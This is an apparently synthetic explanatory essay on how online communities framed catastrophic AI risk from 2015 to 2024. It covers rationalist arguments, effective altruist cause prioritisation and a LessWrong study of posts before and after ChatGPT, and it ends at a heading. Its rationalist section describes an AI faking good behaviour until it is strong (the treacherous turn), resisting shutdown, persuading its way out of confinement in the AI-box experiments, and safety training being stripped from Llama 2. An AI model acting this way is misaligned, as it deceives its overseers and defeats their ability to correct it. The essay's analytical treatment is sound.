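# How different online communities came to frame catastrophic AI risk, 2015–2024

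## Which communities are compared, and what is a frame?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, by any route. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the 2000s. Between 2015 and 2024 the subject spread beyond specialists, and several communities that did much of their talking online came to hold firm and incompatible views of it.

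These communities watched the same advances in AI but feared different outcomes. Rationalists and effective altruists mostly feared that AI would escape human control. Many open-source developers and a good part of the cryptocurrency world feared that a few companies or states would control it. Others scattered through the technology world feared that caution would stop progress.

### Terms and dates

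An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which take their values during training. The maker of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. The maker of a closed model keeps them, and users send their requests to the maker's servers. The practical difference is large. A company with a closed model can watch for abuse, change the terms or switch the thing off, while a company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. Whether that is reassuring or alarming depends on whom you distrust. (People often say "open source" for open-weight models, though in its stricter sense the phrase also covers the code, and on some definitions information about the training data.)

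Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues other goals. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines alignment as the degree to which a system does what we want, but adds that people disagree about "what we want". It could mean what people ask for, what they would choose on reflection, or what is good for them. These can differ even for one person, and combining the wishes of millions of people adds a further difficulty.

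Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk and means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

All the communities reacted to four events:

- In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy them while pursuing a badly chosen goal.
- In December 2015 a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity.
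- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that made the company a household name.
- In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model whose weights it kept to itself, and later that month an open letter asked every laboratory to pause the training of anything more powerful.

### The five communities

The rationalists are the easiest community to locate online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Its readers also gathered around Slate Star Codex, a blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2013 and replaced in 2021 with Astral Codex Ten. The newer blog also has a large audience, and its *ACX Survey Results 2024* covers 5,981 respondents.

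Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of them focus on global health or animal welfare, while others are longtermists, who think that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Both groups debate on the EA Forum, where about 13,700 people logged in during the year to August 2023. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Cheng, 2024) reports 609 valid responses to the forum team's subsequent survey of how people used the site. That is about one in 22 users, and those who responded were presumably more engaged than most.

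Open-source developers share code on GitHub, publish models for download on Hugging Face, and talk in Discord chat rooms. Since 2023 many of them have also used r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. The forum is named after Meta's LLaMA family of models.

Cryptocurrency communities formed around digital money and the blockchains that record it. Much of their conversation happens on Crypto Twitter, a loose group of accounts on X (formerly Twitter). The people who build Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, prefer long blog posts and technical forums. The best-known blog is by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

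The wider technology world is the most loosely defined of the five communities. It includes the programmers, founders and investors who read Hacker News (a link-sharing site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator), as well as users of Reddit's technology sections and technology Twitter. Most of these people have no organised position on AI catastrophe.

LessWrong and the EA Forum have registered users and searchable archives, and they regularly survey their users. Crypto Twitter has no membership list or front page, so claims about what "crypto people" thought rely much more on a few prominent writers.

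The communities also share members, and rationalists and effective altruists share many. Of 542 LessWrong readers who answered the question in 2023, 28 per cent considered themselves effective altruists and another 35 per cent said "sorta". People who complete a long questionnaire are probably more attached to the scene than the average visitor, so the true share among all readers may be lower. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* goes further, contending that the overlapping groups have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper finds this community in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to start effective altruism, explains the closeness by saying that AI safety was "more homegrown", whereas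 global health and farm animal welfare had movements independent of effective altruism.

Still, the two groups recruited differently. Only 4 per cent of the LessWrong readers who answered a survey in 2023 had found the site through effective altruism, while more than a quarter had found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

Money and shared vocabulary linked the other communities. Sam Bankman-Fried, who made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022, until the exchange went bankrupt. Nous Research, which publishes on Hugging Face and describes its work as a collaboration with the open-source community, calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) connects this name to accelerationism, here meaning the view that technological progress should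 go faster. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and opposes slowing AI, also spans several of the five communities.

The division into five communities is therefore one of convenience. Bristow and colleagues list e/acc, open-source developers, the start-up world, the cryptocurrency ("Web3") community, libertarians, regulators and AI security professionals among the identities in the debate, and know of no comprehensive map. They mainly criticize a cruder scheme with only two camps: AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased software, and AI safety researchers, who study the loss of control. These two camps did quarrel. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had recently started working for OpenAI. Aaronson admitted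 that until a few months earlier he had thought the two terms more or less synonymous, and said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". AI ethics researchers had their own journals, conferences and other venues, and they appear in the history of the five communities mostly as critics.

### What a frame is

In the standard account, *Framing* (1993) by the communication scholar Robert Entman, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that picks out some of its features and gives them more salience, which means making them easier to notice, find meaningful or remember. A complete frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and proposes a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels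 as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

Selection can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

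The experiment isolates the effect of wording because its two descriptions are equivalent. In arguments about AI, people who describe the danger differently often also expect different things to happen, so the difference in wording may be a result of their disagreement rather than its source. Calling a description a frame also doesn't settle whether it is true, and even a highly selective description can pick out what matters.

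Entman locates frames in the communicator, the text, the audience and the culture. He suggests defining culture as the frames that most people in a group demonstrably share. By that definition, saying that a community "has" a frame is a claim about most of its members, so a famous blog post is not enough evidence for it. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers absorbed it, and that researchers who only add up positive and negative statements miss which ones stand out. Measuring fear of AI by counting words in forum posts has both problems.

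A single word can also frame an issue. Once a term is widely accepted, speakers who avoid it risk sounding ignorant or not being understood. For example, Bristow and colleagues object to reserving "safety" for human extinction, since this implies that a biased police system is not a safety issue for the people it harms.

### One release, three frames

In a release like GPT-4's, a company announces a model clearly stronger than the last one, sells access to it and keeps the weights private. The table shows, in simplified form, how people could interpret these undisputed facts.

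| | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to align it | One company decides who may use a powerful tool, and how | Fear of the model may delay medicines, growth and better models |
| Cause | Laboratories racing one another | Closed weights, the cost of training, and rules that favour big firms | Alarmed commentators and regulators |
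| Judgement | Gambling with everyone's life is reckless | Unaccountable power is wrong, whoever holds it | Delay has victims too |
| Remedy | Slow down, test, regulate | Publish weights and spread the ability to build | Build and release faster |

People with different frames see different problems in the same model release. Those who fear losing control of AI see the model itself as the problem. Those who fear concentrated power object to how access to the model is controlled, and would welcome an identical model with public weights. Those who fear lost progress welcome the release and worry about how other people react to it.

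Regulation also changes role, from a remedy in the first column to part of the cause in the other two. Open-source developers and accelerationists could therefore oppose the same law while wanting different outcomes. An accelerationist, for example, may be content for a large company to keep its model weights private, as long as it keeps building.

A person can coherently hold two of these frames, believing both that advanced AI might escape control and that no single government should own it. The remedies are harder to reconcile, because openness spreads power but, on the loss-of-control view, also spreads the danger.

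### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

People who use the word "catastrophe" may also have different events in mind. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe. A decisive one is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that wipes out humanity or irreversibly damages it. An accumulative one results from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

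The familiar example of decisive risk is Bostrom's paperclip machine. Somebody gives a superintelligence the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It can make more if nobody switches it off and if it controls more resources, so it removes the people who might interfere and turns the world, including them, into paperclips, all without malice. Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism as an unchecked feedback loop in which each gain in computing power makes the next gain easier and outside intervention harder.

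To illustrate accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Forged video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals exploit household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust anything they see start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy at home to help one another. The scenario involves no superintelligence. Kasirzadeh uses it as a thought experiment to show that such a path is possible, and does not estimate how likely it is.

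Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity ending, so another collapse might not be existential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but not as well why it would be permanent, which it must be to count as existential. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build systems that monitor for warning signs across sectors, but grants that they need a lot of development.

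The distinction brings the frames closer in one respect, because someone who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction can still expect AI to end in disaster through concentrated power. In the 2040 story, a handful of technology conglomerates hold most AI capability, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

The proposed remedies also differ. Kasirzadeh proposes guarding against gradual collapse with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh proposes centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and strict rules for the laboratories. Kasirzadeh wants both at once. But centralised control would put the most powerful systems under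 the supervision of very few people, which people chiefly concerned with the concentration of power would see as a catastrophe in itself.

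## How did rationalists come to see misaligned AI as the main threat?

The people who made misaligned AI their chief worry came out of a circle of technological optimists called the Extropians, libertarians who wanted to overcome ageing, death and other human limits by technical means. From 1991 they argued on an email list about nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and thinking machines. An archive of the list holds about 256,000 messages, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson took part, as did Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who later figured in the early history of cryptocurrency. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, effective altruism and cryptocurrency back to this list.

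In *A double feature on the Extropians*, one reader of the 1996 messages reports being constantly surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and existential risk the members had already covered. A reader who knows how the debate later developed will notice the passages that anticipate it, so this is better evidence that members discussed these ideas than that the ideas dominated.

The list's veterans drew opposite lessons. Max More, a leading Extropian, went on to write a "Proactionary Principle" against what he calls, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, the "disastrous precautionary principle". More, Yudkowsky and two other veterans debated AI again in January 2026. More pointed to the people who will die of ageing without AGI, while Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose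 writer belongs to the pro-AI camp, reports the debate. Membership of the list therefore can't explain the rationalist view by itself, and much of the explanation lies with one member who changed his mind.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky wrote his first essay on superintelligence in 1996, when he was 17. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalls believing in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral, so building one quickly seemed like a good idea. In July 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute later did more than any other organisation to spread the fear of AI, but according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission at its founding was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

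Earlier that year Yudkowsky had started SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list for people who wanted to discuss the most startling future technologies calmly. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, a long-time member remembers that a central question there was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The member eventually agreed, but adds that some others never did.

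In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how his thinking changed. In 2002 he was still modelling AI on the human mind. When a correspondent pointed this out, he replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to build. He abandoned this approach because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. He could now compare human intelligence, natural selection and the device in his story. All three pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

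On this view, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years.

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a fundamental mistrust behind the reasoning and traces it through Yudkowsky's favourite examples. One concerns biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to restrain their breeding for the good of the group. When an experimenter later selected groups of beetles for small populations, the beetles took to eating the young, a harsher solution than the biologists had hoped for. A reader who starts with more trust in how things turn out may accept each step of the argument about AI and still expect a better outcome.

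LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking, became the home of AI fears because Yudkowsky decided to train the AI safety researchers he needed by teaching them rationality first. He had found that people on SL4 could not follow his reasoning, tried to teach them probability theory, failed and withdrew to work on AI safety alone. He changed his approach when that also went slowly, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. From November 2006 he and Hanson wrote the group blog Overcoming Bias. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, where they became known as the Sequences. Many readers came for advice on avoiding mistakes in reasoning and found his case about AI in the same collection.

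LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013. Then prominent writers left for their own blogs, and much of the community's social life moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Activity on the site reached its low point in 2016–17, before a rebuilt version revived it.

### The argument step by step

The rationalists built their argument that misaligned AI was the main threat mostly from existing ideas. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, dated these ideas one by one and found that they had circulated for decades, often through fiction.

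The chain starts from the claim that goals are independent of intelligence. Suppose a machine scores each action *a* it could take:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*

P(*o* | *a*) is the machine's estimate of how likely an outcome is if it takes that action, and U(*o*) is how much it values the outcome. It takes the action with the highest score. Greater intelligence improves the forecasts, P, but doesn't determine the values, U, so equally good forecasts can serve a wish to cure malaria or a wish to make paperclips. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, after the geometric term for directions at right angles. It contradicts Yudkowsky's reassuring 1997 position that a mind clever enough would discover what is right and do it. But the thesis only covers which minds are possible, not which ones people will build.

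Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with almost any final goal would have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Staying switched on and having more resources would help a machine cure malaria just as they would help Bostrom's paperclip machine make paperclips. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program protects itself and gathers resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The reasoning depends on the goal being far-reaching, however, since more resources would be of little use to a machine that only wants to finish one calculation in the next second.

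The last step in the argument is that people could not correct a superior agent afterwards. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that machines able to design better machines could improve very rapidly, and in 1970 that switching off the power might fail because the machine would outwit whoever tried it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made the same argument against physical confinement in 1993. Bostrom added the "treacherous turn", the idea that a weak machine that understands its position has reason to behave well until it is strong. Good behaviour in tests would then give little reassurance, and people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

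In 2002, Yudkowsky ran two role-playing experiments to illustrate how an AI might talk its way out of confinement. In each, he played the AI and exchanged text messages with a volunteer whose job was to keep it confined. Both volunteers let him out. He never published the conversations, so others cannot judge what persuaded them. The volunteers were also mailing list members who enjoyed discussing superintelligence, so their decisions are weak evidence of how a security team would respond.

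None of this yet explains why the machine's builders wouldn't give it a good goal. The older answer was that human values are too complicated to write down. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up controlling every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. The machine-learning answer is that nobody writes the goal at all. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well, and several different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour later.

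Some rationalists have disputed this step. The LessWrong post *Varieties of Doom* argues, against Bostrom, that AI systems will probably understand what people mean by their instructions well before they become superintelligent. A commenter correctly replied that Bostrom had granted this and was worried about a machine that understands what its makers meant but pursues something else. Still, language models learn a great deal about human wishes by learning to predict human text, which makes the Williamson kind of blunder less likely than it looked when simple rules seemed to be the only option.

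In another objection, posted under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, a commenter called Roko doubted that minds have to be maximisers and gave the example of a program that flips forever between two states. Another commenter answered that one could define a utility function that rewards flipping. Roko then pointed out that if a utility function can be defined over whole histories, every possible system maximises something. A definition that covers everything gives no reason to expect a system to seize resources, so the argument needs the narrower claim that advanced AI will pursue far-reaching aims across many situations. Yudkowsky accepted that humans are not tidy maximisers but did not think this weakened the insight.

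### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted that machines might one day outdo people at everything, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would happen. They debated this on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools for improving its own tools were so good that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries, and to consider what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance of doing so. He thought that economies grow through many modest innovations, which spread as firms trade with and copy one another, so a single project would not leap far ahead of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the project would have to do something comparable to the invention of brains, and he thought AI was comparable.

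If no single system gets far ahead, other people and systems are still around to correct one that goes wrong, which makes the last step of the argument considerably weaker. That step still has some force, because people could also lose influence gradually in an economy full of machines.

The large language models that followed lend some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies built comparable models within months of each other, at great expense, which looks like what Hanson expected. But one general method worked well on a very wide range of tasks, which looks more like what Yudkowsky expected.

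### The darker turn of 2022

After 2013, MIRI focused on mathematical research and largely gave up public outreach. It received money from cryptocurrency donors, including Buterin, and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, which gave $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. By then, effective altruists had adopted much of the rationalists' argument about AI. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default, for fear of helping people build dangerous systems. At the end of 2020 it announced that its leaders had lost most of their hope in the main line of research it had begun in 2017.

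Yudkowsky made the pessimism public in April 2022, in a post dated April Fools' Day that few readers took as a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should instead "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever raised the odds of survival, however low they were. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed in June and gave some forty reasons for this pessimism. Many of them concern the first AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that this system's alignment would have to work the first time, using methods developed on weaker systems that behaved differently. He also argued that training a system on a goal does not make the system adopt that goal. Natural selection, for example, "trained" humans only to leave descendants, yet they invented contraception.

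Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, replied the same month. He agreed that AI might well take control from humanity for good and that the world was not taking the problem seriously enough, but he thought Yudkowsky was more confident than the arguments justified. In Christiano's view, Yudkowsky conflated the claim that some critical attempt must succeed the first time with the claim that researchers can learn nothing useful from experiments before it, which doesn't follow. Christiano also expected that AI systems too weak to overpower anyone would speed up research, including alignment research, long before one could suddenly defeat humanity.

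Hanson doubted that the main scenario would happen, whereas Christiano agreed that misaligned AI was a threat but disputed how likely catastrophe was and how it would happen. By 2023 LessWrong's moderators were recommending both "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply to newcomers who wanted to write about AI. The forum's standard reading therefore included a serious disagreement, though both writers thought misaligned AI could end human control of the future.

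Some people wished that Yudkowsky would keep his pessimism about AI to himself. Häggström at first had doubts too, but came to think that he should speak. Alignment researchers sometimes describe the problem's possible difficulty on a scale that runs from the steam engine, through the Apollo project, to P versus NP, one of the hardest open problems in computer science. Häggström (2024) thinks that if Yudkowsky believes, after decades of work, that alignment is near the hard end, his silence would strengthen a falsely optimistic consensus, which might lead a developer to release a system that only looked safe in the laboratory. This is a good reason for him to speak but a weaker reason for others to believe him, since decades without a solution may show either that the problem is hard or that his approach was wrong. MIRI also turned to advocacy. Yudkowsky campaigned in 2023 for a halt to advanced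 AI development, and the institute set up a technical governance team in 2024.

### Who reads LessWrong, and how it filters

LessWrong's 2023 survey drew 558 respondents, few for a site with well over a million visits a month. Their median age was 29, and 89 per cent were male at birth. About 79 per cent were white, half lived in the United States, and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. More than half worked in computing. Two thirds were atheists, and 64 per cent favoured consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. The average reported IQ was 134, but only a quarter of respondents gave a figure, and people with low scores seldom volunteer them.

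A community like this probably finds an argument made of abstract steps and probabilities more appealing than most people do. The site's rules add to that appeal.

LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it appears. In spring 2023, when traffic was double the previous year's, they began rejecting more of these submissions and publishing the rejected ones, usually with a reason, so that anyone could check their judgement. The standard reasons in the site's *Rejected Content Section* include muddled reasoning, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, and missing "rationality basics" such as stating uncertainty in numbers. The moderators hold posts about AI to a higher standard because they receive so many, and they advise new users to understand the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence before writing one.

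That advice is reasonable for a forum whose members are tired of explaining why people may not be able to unplug a superintelligence. But it also means that newcomers who reject the argument have to learn its vocabulary before they can disagree with it. Commenters on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* saw the problem. One wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and warned of groupthink, while adding that a lot of criticism repeats old points. Another distinguished between challenging the basic assumptions, which they said should be welcome, and repeating an objection that members had spent hundreds of hours answering. Moderators have to make that distinction quickly, many times a day.

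Voting has a similar effect. Members earn karma when others vote for their posts and comments, and members with more karma have heavier votes. An ordinary vote counts for one point from a new member and two from a member with 1,000 karma, according to LessWrong's *Vote strength* page. Members can also cast strong votes. On the EA Forum, which uses closely related software, a strong vote counts for one point from a newcomer, six at 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and sixteen at 500,000, according to that forum's own *Vote strength* page. The system rewards people whom earlier members found worth reading, which keeps quality up but also gives the views of earlier members a lasting advantage. Nobody seems to have measured how large this advantage is.

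### What changed after ChatGPT

One research team studied whether the release of ChatGPT changed what LessWrong users worried about. The team collected posts that users had tagged with AI risk or alignment from the year before the release and the year after, 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, which gave them 884 posts to classify.

The researchers first used software to group the posts and comments into 108 topics. They then read twenty popular items from two of those topics and studied six whole posts in detail. They found two ways of writing about danger. Posts about abstract risk argued philosophically about the classic case, in which a future superintelligence destroys humanity because of its own goals. Posts about tangible risk described people misusing existing systems and cited experiments. One reported stripping the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

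Next they wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, used a small language model to measure how closely each post resembled each set, and put the post in the category it resembled more. To check the method, three members of the team classified 40 posts by hand and agreed on an answer for each. The program matched their answers 85 per cent of the time, though with so few posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 93 per cent.

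The program was decent, but probably a little worse than a human coder. The researchers also say that it outdid the coders, who agreed with one another on 80 per cent of posts, but the program's score measures its agreement with the group's final verdict. If that verdict usually followed the majority, 80 per cent agreement between pairs of coders implies that a typical coder matched it about 90 per cent of the time.

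The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent after it. The team also ran a stricter test on only the clearer posts, 55 per cent of the total, scoring each on a scale from abstract to tangible. The average moved towards the tangible end by 0.41 standard deviations, a bit less than half the typical distance of a score from the average. The researchers call this a medium-to-large effect, but by the usual convention it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5). For GPT-4 the shift was 0.29, and it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts. A weaker result is partly to be expected, because the "before" period for GPT-4 includes more than three months when ChatGPT was already out.

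I would trust the direction of the change more than its size. One of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT. Posts written before its release couldn't do that, so later posts may have scored as more tangible merely because they discussed the product. The forum's authors also changed, with an influx of newcomers and stricter moderation of AI posts from the spring of 2023. The study doesn't show whether existing members changed their emphasis or newcomers brought a different one. Abstract posts still made up about 60 per cent of the total in the year after ChatGPT's release.

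The team also claims that the forum rebalanced its attention as a whole rather than splitting into camps. They base this on the share of authors who wrote both kinds of post, which was 94 per cent when nearly all posts were included and 2.3 per cent among the most clear-cut posts. The researchers interpret these figures as a sign of a shared conversation with a few specialists at either end.

Neither number supports that reading. The 94 per cent figure would require about 427 of the 454 post authors to have written a tangible post. But even if 39.5 per cent of all 884 posts were tangible, there would be only about 350 such posts, so at most about 350 people could have written one. The calculation must have used a looser rule, perhaps counting a post that resembled both sets of sentences as an example of both. If so, the high figure mostly reflects how many posts are ambiguous. The 2.3 per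 cent figure has the opposite problem. Authors wrote about two posts each on average, so once the ambiguous posts are removed, most of the remaining authors have only one post left and can't appear on both sides, whatever they believe.

A better test would include only authors with several clear posts and check whether they mixed the two kinds less often than chance would predict. Many posts blend both worries, so it is plausible that LessWrong had no camps, but this is unproven until someone runs that test.

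The study also has no comparison forum, so its figures can't distinguish a change in rationalist thinking from a change in what the whole internet was talking about. ChatGPT gave people everywhere a concrete system to worry about, and posts on Hacker News or Reddit may have shifted in the same way or further.

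## How did effective altruism move from global poverty towards AI risk?

Effective altruists began with charity and later came to fear misaligned AI. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, traces the movement to two organisations that began in 2007. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in New York to rank charities by the lives they saved or improved per dollar. At Oxford, the philosophy graduate student Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promised at least a tenth of their income to fighting poverty in developing countries. MacAskill helped relaunch it in 2009, and in 2011 he and another Oxford student, Benjamin Todd, started a careers service called 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life. In February 2012, the Centre for Effective Altruism brought both Oxford projects under one name.

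The charities most closely linked with the movement gave out malaria nets, deworming pills and cash. When effective altruists first rated causes in a survey, in 2015, global poverty led by a wide margin. By 2024, AI risk was rated as highly as global poverty.

### Comparing causes by numbers

Part of the explanation is the movement's method, which names no cause in advance. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* justifies it with a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. If intuition is that bad at size, even rough numbers should improve on it. The usual framework, which Open Philanthropy created and 80,000 Hours developed, multiplies three factors:

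good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability (80,000 Hours calls it solvability) is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources that one extra dollar brings.

Multiplying a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on reducing factory farming. It also assumes that each doubling of resources solves roughly the same share of a problem. On that assumption, if the two problems are otherwise alike, a dollar goes about 3,000 times as far against factory farming because it is more neglected.

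*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight, with too little justification, to how neglected a problem is. 80,000 Hours itself concedes that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. Few institutes work on preventing ageing, for example, but many scientists think the problem is too hard, which may be a good reason to neglect it.

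In the mid-2010s AI safety did very well on neglectedness, since only a few small groups worked on it. It did much less well on tractability, because nobody knew how to align a superintelligence or how much progress doubling the budget would bring. The case for working on it therefore relied heavily on scale. In practice 80,000 Hours judges scale by what matters most for future generations, and its scoring table gives a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as eliminating extreme poverty, though it describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain.

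### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Longtermism extends an idea that effective altruists already held. The philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired the giving pledge, had argued that physical distance does not weaken the duty to save a child's life. Longtermists say the same of distance in time. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, the interests of future people soon outweigh those of present people in longtermists' calculations.

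Suppose a donor has $1 million and bednets save one life for every $5,000, so the money would save 200 lives. Suppose also that the same sum, spent on AI safety research, would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. An option's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the research saves 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the bednets. But if 10 trillion more people would live in the future as long as humanity survives, and they count too, the research saves about 100,000 lives in expectation, roughly 500 times as many as the bednets. Both calculations use the same estimate of how much the research reduces the risk, and differ only in how many people they count.

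The standard objection is that the one-in-100-million figure has no evidence behind it. With 10 trillion future people at stake, the research does more good than the bednets if it lowers the risk by more than one in 50 billion, a change too small for any data to distinguish from zero. Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. A way of choosing causes that accepts this reasoning will also favour whichever campaigner describes the largest future.

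The usual reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging is that AI catastrophe isn't improbable. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), the Future Fund, a grant-maker that Bankman-Fried financed, estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI. That answers the comparison only in part, because the value of a donation depends on how much it changes the risk, and $1 million may barely reduce a 15 per cent risk. Voters also act on tiny chances of deciding an election, but statisticians can estimate those chances from past results.

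It is also unclear whether the effect was good or bad. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. People who think the danger is a race between laboratories can reasonably doubt that this grant lowered the risk.

A donor who follows the calculation above has to be risk-neutral, but effective altruists are divided about taking such large gambles. In the 2022 survey, 66 per cent were comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact projects. Only 37 per cent endorsed being "roughly risk-neutral" even if that raised the odds of having no impact at all, and 41 per cent disagreed.

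By 2022 some effective altruists thought the case for working on AI risk no longer depended on the distant future. If $1 million can cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 40 million, it does more good than the same money spent on malaria bednets, even counting only people alive today. Scott Alexander wrote that year that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within the lifetime of anyone under about 50. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that a 1 per cent chance of this was reason enough to act, and that introductions to effective altruism should leave out the philosophy. This case for AI safety needs fewer moral premises, but it depends on a much stronger claim about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

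### What the surveys recorded

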